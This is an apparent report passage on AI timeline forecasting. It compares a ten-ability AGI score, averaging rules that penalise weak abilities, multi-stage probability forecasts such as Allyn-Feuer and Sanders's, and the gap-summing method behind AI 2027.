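An episode at OpenAI shows how scarce computing power is. In August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the number of chips allocated to one kind of Astra training fell by 59% over the following week. Training of other models quickly took up about 85% of the freed capacity. OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since January 2025, but the company also had more chips, so faster agents can't explain the whole increase.

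## A forecast built on ten human abilities

Another way to forecast AI is to list the abilities that make up human intelligence, measure which ones AI lacks, and estimate how hard each gap will be to close. Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety did this in October 2025, using *A Definition of AGI*, a paper he wrote with Hendrycks and others. He expects that ordinary engineering will be enough to fix AI's poor vision, but that fixing its poor memory will require a breakthrough.

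### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which has shaped almost all the major intelligence tests of recent decades. Psychologists built the theory with factor analysis, a method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at rotating shapes in their heads also tend to be good at spotting hidden figures, both skills probably depend on one broader ability. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as finding a path through a maze, at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch.

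Each of their ten abilities is worth 10 points, and a total of 100% counts as AGI.

| Ability | Examples of what the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding typos, understanding a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Logic puzzles, planning a trip | 0 | 7 |
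| Working memory | Reordering a list, recalling a set of images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story after 48 hours of other experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Describing pictures, reading clocks | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading quickly, reacting to a signal | 3 | 3 |
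| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Some of the tests have a pass mark on an existing benchmark. Others are only descriptions with a few examples, so a person has to judge whether the model can do the task, and two graders could reach different totals.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) gives GPT-5 a score of 58%, probably from an earlier version of the table. The extra point must be in working memory, because the figures for the other nine abilities match. The four parts of GPT-5's working-memory score add up to 4, so the total consistent with them is 57%.

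### How the definition scores sight

Sight matters for two of the ten abilities in particular. The next table shows GPT-5's score on each part of those two. GPT-4 scored zero on every part except working memory for text, where it got both points.

| Ability | Part | Points available | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | Perception | 4 | 2 |
| Visual processing | Generating images and video | 3 | 2 |
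| Visual processing | Visual reasoning | 2 | 0 |
| Visual processing | Scanning a complicated picture | 1 | 0 |
| Working memory | Text | 2 | 2 |
| Working memory | Sound | 2 | 0 |
| Working memory | Images, spaces and video | 4 | 1 |
| Working memory | Linking text, sound and images | 2 | 1 |

Perception covers five tasks: recognising objects, describing images, describing clips, spotting what is odd or missing in an image, and spotting implausible events in a clip. A model gets 2 points for mastering one task and 4 only for mastering all five, so GPT-5 could have mastered anywhere from one to four tasks. Mastering the last task requires a score above 85% on IntPhys 2, the test of possible and impossible events on which the best models did little better than chance.

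A model gets credit for visual reasoning only if it scores above 80% on each of five benchmarks, which cover spatial puzzles, mental rotation and folding, charts, judging physical movements, and clocks. A model that passes only four gets zero, the same as a model that can't see at all.

Four tasks, worth a point each, test the visual part of working memory. The model has to recall images, edit a picture step by step, keep track of where things are in a room, and answer questions about a film of up to three hours. In one example, it watches a video of a kitchen and must say whether the stove would be to its left if it stood at the refrigerator facing the window.

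The pass marks are demanding. The kitchen task requires more than 80% on the VSI-Bench benchmark, but people score 79.2%, according to a comparison on Hugging Face. GPT-5 scored 55% on VSI-Bench. On MindCube, another test of spatial memory, it scored 56% and people scored 95%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that 100% describes a "highly proficient" person, so many well-educated adults would fall short of the standard meant to describe them.

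Visual processing and visual working memory account for 9 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacks. The picture version of Raven's matrices probably accounts for 2 more, which would bring the share due to images and video to about a quarter. Long-term memory storage accounts for another 10 points.

### Three sizes of advance

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) sorts these gaps by the size of the advance each one needs. The smallest is ordinary research and engineering, which improves known methods a little at a time. Next is a standard breakthrough, such as OpenAI's first reasoning model in 2024. The largest is a paradigm shift, which reshapes the field as pretrained transformers did (the kind of network behind today's language models). The table gives the paper's evidence from 2025.

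| Gap | Evidence in 2025 | Advance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | GPT-4o 43.8%, GPT-5 70.8%, people 88.9% on part of SPACE, a spatial benchmark | Ordinary engineering |
| Intuitive physics | Near chance on IntPhys 2 | Ordinary engineering |
| Spatial memory | GPT-4o 38.8%, GPT-5 59.7% on MindCube | Ordinary engineering |
| Hearing and voice | A start-up's voice models beat those of the largest labs | Ordinary engineering |
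| Speed with images, sound and tools | Speed and cost improving every year | Ordinary engineering |
| Invented facts | GPT-5 over 30% on a factual test, Claude models far lower | Ordinary engineering |
| Long-term memory storage | Zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5 | Standard breakthrough |

In their view, none of the gaps needs a paradigm shift. Long-term memory is the hardest to close because a model learns nothing lasting once its training ends. They think the solution might be to keep updating the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and they point out that the leading labs are already working on the problem.

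The evidence for ordinary engineering is strongest where scores were already rising. The SPACE score rose by 27 points in the 15 months between GPT-4o (May 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025). At that pace it would pass the 80% mark about five months later. MindCube scores were rising more slowly and would reach the 90% mark in mid-2027. Intuitive physics had no such trend. Khoja and Hiscott argue that general progress tends to lift many abilities at once, which is reasonable, but applying it to intuitive physics is a guess. LeCun would put the intuitive physics gap in a higher class.

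Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The total score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and at that rate it would reach 95% around September 2028, close to Khoja's median. But this trend is weak support for the forecast, because 12 of the 30 points came from adding image and sound input, a gain that can't be repeated.

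The 95% threshold also makes some gaps matter much more than others. Scores go up in whole points, so a model above 95% can have lost at most 4. It could fail IntPhys 2 and get nothing for visual reasoning, losing 2 points on each, and still score 96%. The forecast could therefore come true while AI still had two of the visual weaknesses that this definition measures. Long-term memory is worth 10 points, and a model would need at least 6 of them to score above 95%.

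### What has happened since

Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, uses their 2025 scores. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a public dashboard from the organisation behind the definition that tracks the industry's progress towards AGI on this measure. Without an official breakdown for a 2026 model, the best way to check Khoja's sorting is with tests of the separate abilities.

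Models' understanding of still images has improved about as he expected. Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.4% on CharXiv, a chart-reading test that is one of the five visual reasoning benchmarks, passing its 80% mark only a month after the forecast. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests models' ability to find things on a detailed screen, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11.4% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.7%. OpenAI reports 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra.

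On-the-spot reasoning has improved even faster. GPT-5 lost a point for failing to adapt when the rules of a task change without warning, a skill Hendrycks and colleagues link to ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and Astra later scored 99.9%. The developers haven't disclosed how they made most of these gains, so some may have required more than ordinary engineering.

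Progress has been less even than these scores suggest. Gemini 3 Pro led the Center for AI Safety's vision tests in December 2025. But Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* compared later models on a set of image tasks and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 did well, while the Gemini models did not do well. The article treats vision as a test of whether more data and computing power produce general intelligence. It argues that general intelligence may be far off if models get dramatically better at mathematics but only slightly better at images.

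For spatial memory, Epoch AI still describes the best models as far below people on MindCube. For mental rotation and folding, Epoch AI's *SpatialViz-Bench* takes its scores only from the benchmark's original paper, so it doesn't show whether newer models have caught up. Intuitive physics is also unresolved, because the published IntPhys 2 results don't include the newest general-purpose models.

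The gap in long-term memory has a workaround but no clear solution. In OpenAI's coding agent, Astra can keep notes when its context window fills up and search what it read earlier. This helps with long projects, but the notes don't change the model itself. Hendrycks and colleagues test long-term memory in a new session with external tools switched off, so a model that relies on searchable notes would probably score zero. Even with perfect scores on everything else, it would then score 90% overall, and better visual perception could not raise it past Khoja's threshold.

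Hallucination, the invention of facts, is also hard to judge. OpenAI reports a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra, just under the definition's limit of 5%, but its test appears to measure false claims about the model's own capabilities, whereas the definition uses factual questions.

### Averages and weakest abilities

The AGI score is an average, so strength in one ability can offset weakness in another, even if the weaker ability limits the whole system. Khoja and Hiscott write that a system is arguably "only as strong as its weakest link", and the definition paper compares a mind to an engine limited by its worst part.

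Fourati's alternative uses the generalised mean, a family of averages with an adjustable penalty for uneven scores. For *n* abilities with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, it is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls without limit it approaches the lowest score. Suppose a system scores 90% on nine abilities and 30% on the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is (9 × 90 + 30) / 10 = 84%, and its harmonic mean is

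$$\frac{10}{\frac{9}{90} + \frac{1}{30}} = 75\%.$$

The next table compares this system with one whose tenth ability is at 1%.

| Rule | Tenth ability at 30% | Tenth ability at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 84 | 81 |
| Geometric mean | 81 | 57 |
| Harmonic mean | 75 | 9 |
| Lowest score | 30 | 1 |

A score of 30% on one ability lowers the overall score only moderately under the first three rules. A score near zero still hardly lowers the arithmetic mean but brings the harmonic mean close to zero.

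GPT-5 is such a case because it scores zero on long-term memory storage. Fourati finds that its scores have an arithmetic mean of 58%, a geometric mean of 16% and a harmonic mean of 0%. Averaging the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1 gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

The 16% depends on how Fourati handles a score of zero. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with one millionth of a full score. Replacing it with 1% of a full score instead would raise the geometric mean from 16% to 39%, though GPT-5 would be no more capable. The 24% figure depends on the same choice.

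Fourati also simulates a model whose memory storage improves from 0 to 30% while nothing else changes. The table below shows the results for that case using Fourati's formula and adds a case where visual processing improves by 30 points instead.

| Change to GPT-5 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 16 | 0 |
| Visual processing from 40 to 70 | 61 | 17 | 0 |
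| Long-term memory storage from 0 to 30 | 61 | 55 | 50 |

The two improvements raise the arithmetic mean equally, but under the stricter rules, better vision adds almost nothing to the score until memory improves. So a forecaster who uses an average will expect every gain in vision to bring AGI closer, while one who looks at the weakest ability will ignore those gains for now and watch memory.

The right rule for forecasting AI's effects depends on whether an agent can work around its weak abilities, so no single value of *p* fits every job. An average works when an agent edits a spreadsheet through code, because its strength in text makes up for its poor sight. When a job takes months and the agent can't retain what it learns, its other strengths may not help much, and its weakest ability sets the limit.

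Fourati supports the 24% figure by noting that GPT-5 scored about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is much closer to 24% than to 58%. The two measures probably no longer match, because Astra scores 95% on ARC-AGI-2, while under Fourati's method a model with no long-term memory can't score above about 38%, even with full marks on everything else.

How strict a rule is also depends on which abilities are on its list. Fourati applied the same method to 17 ordinary benchmarks and got 67% for Gemini 3 Pro, close to its arithmetic mean of 72%. None of the 17 tests whether a model remembers anything from one session to the next, so no zero pulled the score down.

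Hendrycks and colleagues agree that a total score can mislead. They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero on memory storage, which would have "a form of 'amnesia'", and they recommend publishing all ten scores. Burnell and colleagues also report a profile of ten abilities, and compare a system's score on each with the scores of a sample of people. One of their standards requires a system to beat the median person on all ten, so its weakest ability determines whether it passes.

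### Arbitrary weights and human categories

Giving the ten abilities equal weight is easy to criticize. Moving a mouse pointer quickly gets 1 point, half as much as all of visual reasoning. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory of human abilities but gives half the total to a group of sensory and motor abilities that includes visual processing. A system with 90% on the other abilities and 40% on that group would score 65% overall. It would score 85% if the weak group counted as one ability in ten, as sight does for Hendrycks and colleagues.

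Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they chose equal weights because nobody knows which abilities matter most in an AI, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. Fixing the list in advance does stop a system from passing on a favourable subset of tests, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out. The same paper says the remaining choices, such as the weights, need to be disclosed.

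A deeper objection is that the categories come from studies of people. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and the human theory depends on this pattern. AI models may not share it. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) cites an analysis by Krakauer of how models differ across four benchmarks. Among models from 2023 and 2024, a single underlying factor explained 92% of the variation. Once reasoning models arrived, it explained 64%, and a second, independent factor explained most of the rest. Four benchmarks are too few to map the abilities of AI, but the change suggests that a model's skill at mathematics now predicts its other skills less well than it used to.

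Hendrycks and colleagues partly anticipate this. They note that reasoning puzzles predict how well people do on other mental tests but may not do so for AI, so they use the puzzles only to measure reasoning. This makes the individual scores easier to defend than the total, because it does not settle whether ten human abilities are the right parts to add up.

### Transformative AI with a low score

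A model could transform the economy long before it reached 95%. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, gives the example of a system that is superb at scientific research but can't do most other jobs. Todd also doubts that even 100% would be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities are hard to turn into a test.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their score doesn't directly predict automation, and that their "Recursive AI" could arrive before AGI. Khoja's dates are therefore forecasts of a test result, and they apply to transformative AI only if it must have nearly the full range of human abilities.

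In one of his forecasts, Todd gives about a 25% chance that AI will be able to automate AI research before 2029. Khoja gives about a 50% chance of a score above 95% by the same date. Khoja may simply be more optimistic, but his milestone is also easier in one respect. Most of the ten abilities involve tasks that an educated adult finds simple, such as recalling a face or reading a clock, whereas very few educated adults could run a research programme at a leading AI laboratory.

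## Forecasts that require several problems to be solved together

Khoja expects ordinary engineering to close most of AI's gaps. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, is much more pessimistic. In November 2025 Bouchard listed six basic research problems, including learning from video, that would have to be solved to reach AGI. Bouchard defines AGI as a system that thinks, plans, learns and solves problems as competently as a person.

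Bouchard argues that language models have made no progress on any of the six problems and that larger models won't solve them. Bouchard thinks all six are unlikely to be solved soon, which makes AGI very unlikely within five to ten years. Bouchard won't guess whether AGI is 30 years away or 120, because nobody can predict when basic research will succeed.

### Progress on the six problems

| Problem | Bouchard's illustration | Evidence by late 2026 |
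|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical planning | Making a sandwich includes getting bread, which includes stepping over the cat | Models complete software tasks that take a person about a week |
| Continual learning | A model stops learning when its training ends | Agents keep notes, but the model itself doesn't change |
| Learning from video | Predicting every pixel produces too many possibilities | V-JEPA 2 can guide a robot arm but does little better than chance on IntPhys 2 |
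| Data efficiency | A model needs about 1,000 photos to recognise bananas | GPT-6 Astra learns new games in few moves, but only after enormous training |
| Generalisation | A system that plays 57 Atari games can't play a 58th | The best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from under 1% to 99.9% |
| Reliability | Self-driving cars that seem to do everything, but not dependably | Waymo has far fewer injury crashes than people, but agents still fail most long office jobs |

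The claim of no progress was too strong even in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the best score on OSWorld's computer tasks rose from 24.5% to 72.6% that year, above the median forecast of 60%. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, rose from 2.0% to 40.7%. Bouchard distrusts simple benchmarks, especially written questions and answers, and prefers to judge the research directly. But an agent can't finish a week of software work without dividing it into smaller jobs, so some progress on planning is hard to deny.

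Bouchard's view of generalisation was better supported in 2025. ARC-AGI-3 scores jumped the next year, which shows that AI systems can quickly make progress on a problem where they seemed to have made none, at least in games with fixed rules.

The case is still strong for continual learning and learning from video, but it is harder to judge for data efficiency. Bouchard's example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the game StarCraft II, which learned from 971,000 human games and then from 60,000 years of playing against itself. At ten minutes a game, the human games alone would take more than 18 years to play continuously. Astra picks up a new game far faster than AlphaStar did, but nobody has shown that Astra's original training used data as efficiently as a child does.

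### When every gap has to close

Even if all six problems remain unsolved, the date of AGI depends on how their solutions are related. If AGI needs *n* gaps to close, and they close at dates $T_1, \dots, T_n$, then AGI can't arrive before the latest of them:

$$T = \max(T_1, \dots, T_n).$$

If the dates are independent, the chance that every gap has closed by year *t* is the product of the separate chances:

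$$P(T \le t) = P(T_1 \le t) \times \cdots \times P(T_n \le t).$$

If five gaps each have an 80% chance of closing by some year, and they close independently, the chance that all five close by then is 0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 33%. If a single advance would close all five, the chance is 80%. It can also be lower than 33% if laboratories can close one gap only by taking researchers and chips away from another. In the extreme case, exactly one gap always stays open, and the chance that all five close is zero.

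Bouchard's conclusion depends heavily on whether the problems are independent. If each of six independent problems had a 61% chance of being solved within ten years, the chance of solving all six would be only 5%, taken here as the meaning of "very unlikely". If one advance would solve all six, the chance would be 61%. So a forecaster can be fairly optimistic about every problem and still agree with Bouchard, but only by treating the problems as largely separate.

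The same effect appears in waiting times. Suppose three gaps each take four years to close on average, and each open gap always has the same chance of closing in the coming year (about 22%), however long people have already worked on it. The time to close each gap then follows an exponential distribution, which suits a problem that will be solved when someone has the right idea.

| How the gaps close | Average wait for all three | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years |
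|---|---|---|---|
| One advance closes all three | 4 years | 71% | 92% |
| Separate teams work on them at the same time | 7.3 years | 36% | 77% |
| Each can start only after the one before | 12 years | 13% | 46% |

The middle row assumes that the teams' results are independent. With three teams at work, the first success comes after 4/3 years on average. The second takes another 4/2 years, because only two teams are left, and the third takes four more, for a total of 7.3 years. For six gaps, the three averages would be 4, 9.8 and 24 years. Doubling the number of gaps therefore doubles the wait when people must solve them in order, but adds only 2.5 years when they can work on them all at once.

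### Causes that several gaps share

Real gaps usually fall somewhere between these cases, because the same things speed up or slow down work on all of them. The supply of chips, for example, affects how many experiments every team can run. Automated research could have a larger effect, since an AI that can improve a video encoder can probably also work on memory.

Suppose there is an even chance that AI automates most research by 2035. If it does, each of five gaps has a 98% chance of closing by 2040, and otherwise 62%. Each gap still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all five close is

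$$0.5 \times 0.98^5 + 0.5 \times 0.62^5 \approx 50\%.$$

The shared cause raises the chance that all five gaps close from 33% to 50% without making any single gap easier to close. Each gap that closes is also evidence that the others will. If four have closed, research has probably sped up, and the chance that the fifth closes rises from 80% to 93%.

Faster research saves the most time when the gaps have to be closed one after another. Suppose three gaps each take four years to close at the present pace, and after two years research becomes three times as fast. Closing them one after another then takes 5.3 years instead of 12, while closing them at the same time takes 2.7 years instead of 4.

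Gaps that share a cause can also be counted as one problem, and perhaps the vision and spatial gaps should be. If each cause has an 80% chance of being solved, the chance of solving all six problems is 26% when each has its own cause and 51% when the six share three causes.

### Ten conditions for 2043

The best-known forecast of this kind is Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023). They wrote it for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK and Sanders worked at OpenAI, so neither was a sceptic about AI in general.

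"Transformative AGI", as they define it, must be able to do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour, and companies must already have deployed it at scale. An AI that matched people at everything but cost too much to replace them wouldn't count. Each probability in the table assumes that the conditions above it have been met.

| Condition | By 2043 | By 2100 |
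|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI learns tasks faster than people do | 40% | Not needed |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 90% |
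| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression doesn't derail it | 95% | 98% |
| All conditions together | 0.4% | 41% |

Multiplying ten probabilities gives a small number unless nearly all of them are high. If ten conditions each have a probability of 79%, the product is about 10%, and each would need a probability of about 93% for the product to reach 50%.

The 60% probability for algorithms is based partly on tasks that AI had failed at for decades. Robots still walked worse than ants. Researchers had mapped all 302 neurons of a tiny worm but couldn't make a simulated worm crawl or eat. Radiology is the example most relevant to visual perception. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called it obvious that AI would outdo radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Seven years later US regulators had approved about 200 algorithms, but there was a worldwide shortage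 of radiologists. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders quote a developer of such software, who says that radiologists don't just match patterns in a flat picture but also reason about the brain in three dimensions, and can recognise a rare condition after seeing a single example.

The 40% for learning is based on how people learn skills. A chef improves by baking one soufflé, tasting it and changing the next. Faster computers don't make the soufflé bake faster, and a hundred chefs baking at once would all start from the same bad recipe. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that if AI had to learn each profession as slowly as a person does, algorithms and hardware that arrived just before 2043 might not produce AI chemists and lawyers until 2073.

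#### Where the 16% comes from

The cost condition is the least likely to be met. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the human brain performs 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second. On 2023 chips, that much computation would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour, so costs would have to fall about 100,000-fold to meet it.

They expect better chips to supply a factor of 10 to 100 and leave the rest to AI that needs less computation than a brain. They don't know how much it will need, so they spread their probability evenly over ten levels, from under a ten-thousandth of a brain to over ten thousand brains. The chance of a low enough cost then depends on how much chips improve:

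| Improvement in chips | Chance | Chance that AI needs little enough computation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 50% | 10% | 5.0% |
| 100-fold | 40% | 20% | 8.0% |
| 1,000-fold | 6% | 30% | 1.8% |
| 10,000-fold or more | 2% | 40% | 0.8% |

The products add up to about 16%. This total leaves out combinations that come to almost exactly $25 an hour. Counting those as successes would raise the total to about 26% and the final estimate from 0.4% to 0.6%.

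### How the estimate has fared

Three and a half years later, several of the technical assumptions look too pessimistic. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used driving as evidence that AI struggles with ordinary jobs, noting that Waymo had worked on it for 14 years without reaching human-level performance. Waymo's cars now crash less often than human drivers do on city streets. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did write that commercial success in self-driving before 2030 wouldn't surprise them.

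The cost estimate has held up less well. Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at the long office tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* cost about $45 per hour of human work, which is within a factor of two of the target, though most of them failed. For short office tasks, the best models cost far less. AI can evidently do a good deal of skilled work with much less computation than this estimate of the brain's computation would suggest. The remaining tasks may need more, so these results don't refute the 16%, but a forecaster starting today would have good reason to choose a higher number.

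Slow, step-by-step learning hasn't held AI back in mathematics and software, where a computer can check thousands of attempts at once. It may still hold AI back in physical work. There is little evidence on robots, and three years is too short a period to judge the chances of war, pandemic or regulation.

Raising the probability of each of the first three conditions to 80% and leaving the other seven unchanged gives an overall probability of 5%. That is about 13 times the original answer, but still half the judges' lowest estimate.

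Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also doubted that early AI would speed up its own development much. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that powered steam engines, and computers helped to design better computers, but neither caused a sudden jump. They thought research was limited more by willingness to spend than by any shortage of clever people. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic is evidence against their view, though a doubling of the pace at one company is well short of a sudden jump.

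### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, described the usual objection to forecasts like this. Almost any event will look unlikely if a forecaster lists enough stages that must all succeed, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies the probabilities.

Yudkowsky's example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver assumed Trump had to pass six stages with a 50% chance at each, which gives 0.5<sup>6</sup>, or about 1.6%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that a low number may have been reasonable in advance. The more likely mistake was in the odds for the later stages. Silver's figures gave Trump only a 25% chance of passing the last two stages even if he had passed the first four, but a candidate who has won that often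 is probably stronger than he first seemed.

*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's list of three errors in forecasts that multiply the probabilities of several stages. The first is to use each stage's probability as it looks today instead of its probability given that every earlier stage has succeeded. The second is that people are reluctant to write down 98% or 99%, so every extra stage lowers the answer. The third is that a list of required stages can leave out other routes to the same result. Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, so the objection is to the numbers and the list. In the example of five gaps with a shared cause, a forecaster who kept using 80% for each stage would get 33% when the right answer was 50%.

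Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss Silver's mistake and deny repeating it. They say their conditions are general enough to cover many routes, and that their conditional probabilities differ from their unconditional ones. For instance, they would give the expansion of chip production a probability much lower than 46% if they weren't assuming that cheap AGI was on its way. They also offer the 41% estimate for 2100 as proof that the method can produce a high number.

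The 2100 figure shows that the method isn't rigged, but not that the conditional probabilities for 2043 are right. The forecast gives a 60% chance of good, cheap robots, assuming the world already has AI that matches people, learns faster than they do and costs under $25 an hour. That estimate makes sense only if a vast supply of artificial engineers wouldn't speed up robotics much.

#### Obstacles that delay without blocking

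In the forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a critic whom Sanders addresses as Paul argues that many of the paper's conditions aren't real requirements. A war over Taiwan, for example, would set AGI back some years without making it impossible, and faster progress elsewhere could make up the lost time. The critic compares the paper's method to adding five random numbers that are each equally likely to be above or below average. The total has a 50% chance of being above average, but requiring all five numbers to be above average reduces the chance to 1 in 32.

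Suppose AGI would arrive in 2036 if nothing went wrong. A war that delayed it by four years would still leave it before the 2043 deadline, but the same war would push it past the deadline if AGI were due in 2041. Sanders replied that the 70% is the chance that war doesn't delay AGI beyond 2043, which is higher than the chance of no war. He added that he and Allyn-Feuer expect AGI to come near the end of the period, if it comes at all, leaving little time for delays. But this makes the condition depend on the date that the forecast is meant to estimate. Dropping all five derailments would raise the final probability only to 1.1%, so this dispute matters less than the one about technology.

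Learning speed raises the same problem. Sanders agreed that it wouldn't be an obstacle if AGI already existed in 2023, whereas AGI invented in 2038 would leave about four years to teach it nearly every job. One probability can't describe both cases, so a forecast that gave each condition a range of dates would work better than one built from ten yes-or-no questions.

The critic also cited vision as evidence against the cost estimate. The critic argued that if each neuron did as much computation as the paper assumes, matching the brain's visual system should take millions of times more computing power than anyone had ever used, yet AI already matched people on a range of measurable visual tasks. Sanders replied that AI would not have to simulate neurons precisely, and that machines were already far better than brains at some things.

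Sanders and the critic agreed that their main disagreement was over how much AI would speed up its own improvement. They also had different targets in mind. The critic cared about AI's overall economic effect and expected AI to transform the economy well before it could do every human task. Sanders said he would have given higher probabilities for a looser target, such as AI that doubled the size of the world economy.

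Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to change the numbers, and suggest that when conditions rise and fall together, readers keep the least likely one and set the others to 100%. For the five technical conditions, that leaves only the 16% for cost, and the overall probability becomes 6%. So even if all five shared a single cause, an early date would still be unlikely if the cost estimate is right. If cost were no longer an obstacle, the same rule would leave the 40% for learning and give 15%, which is within the judges' range.

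### Adding a time for each gap

Another method starts with a test that AI is about to master and estimates how much longer the remaining gaps will take to close. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used it for AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over its own development. The forecast is for a "superhuman coder", a narrower target than an AI that can do all human work. A superhuman coder can do any coding task in AI research that a leading company's best engineer can do. Using 5% of its computing power, the company must also be able to run 30 such agents for every human engineer, each working 30 times as fast as that best engineer.

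Lifland and Jurkovic started their forecast from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which people work for up to eight hours. They expected AI to match the best people on it in about 2026, then estimated how many months each remaining gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. The table gives their median estimates and those of FutureSearch, a forecasting company.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
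|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large bodies of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, without tests to check the work | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they hadn't thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

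Perception isn't on the list. That is reasonable for an AI that works on code, and any trouble with charts or screens would fall under the last gap. But the omission means the forecast can't support an early date for robots or for office work that depends on sight.

Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so AI crosses the gaps in order and the times add up. Lifland and Jurkovic also assume that the sizes of the gaps are correlated, with a coefficient of 0.7, so if one turns out to be large, the others probably will too. Correlation doesn't change the average total wait, but it makes very early and very late dates more likely. In the example of three gaps closed in order, if all three always took equally long, the average would stay at 12 years, but the chance of finishing within five years would rise from 13% to 34%, and the chance of needing more than 25 years from 5% to 12%.

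In the simulation, research then speeds up as AI crosses the gaps. In Lifland's median case, algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast by the time the superhuman coder arrives. His version gave a median date of December 2028, Jurkovic's gave 2027, and FutureSearch's gave 2032.

### Criticism of the gap list

A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* argues that the method has a poor record because people are bad at guessing which abilities a job needs, so new gaps appear once AI closes the listed ones. The reply there is that with earlier tests, it was usually clearer that passing them would leave AI far from its goal, but it concedes that people once thought chess would require general intelligence. The allowance for unknown gaps helps, but its size is a guess, and FutureSearch's figure for it is almost five times Jurkovic's.

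*Superhuman coding in AI 2027* argues for later dates because even a single project requires a team of agents to choose an approach, divide the work and combine the results. It also warns that forecasting within a model makes it hard to consider everything that could cause a delay. Allowing for such factors moved FutureSearch's date from 2032 to 2033 and Lifland's from 2028 to 2030.

The largest gap, longer projects, also had a mathematical weakness. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes three months, the middle of his range, then all future doublings together take

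$$3 + 3(0.9) + 3(0.9)^2 + \cdots = \frac{3}{1 - 0.9} = 30 \text{ months}.$$

In these runs the horizon would be infinite after 30 months, so the length of project the coder must handle hardly matters. In May 2025 Lifland treated this kind of growth as less likely at first and more likely as horizons lengthen. He also gave more weight to diminishing returns in research. These and smaller changes moved his median to March 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to 2095.

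### From listed gaps to a measured speed-up

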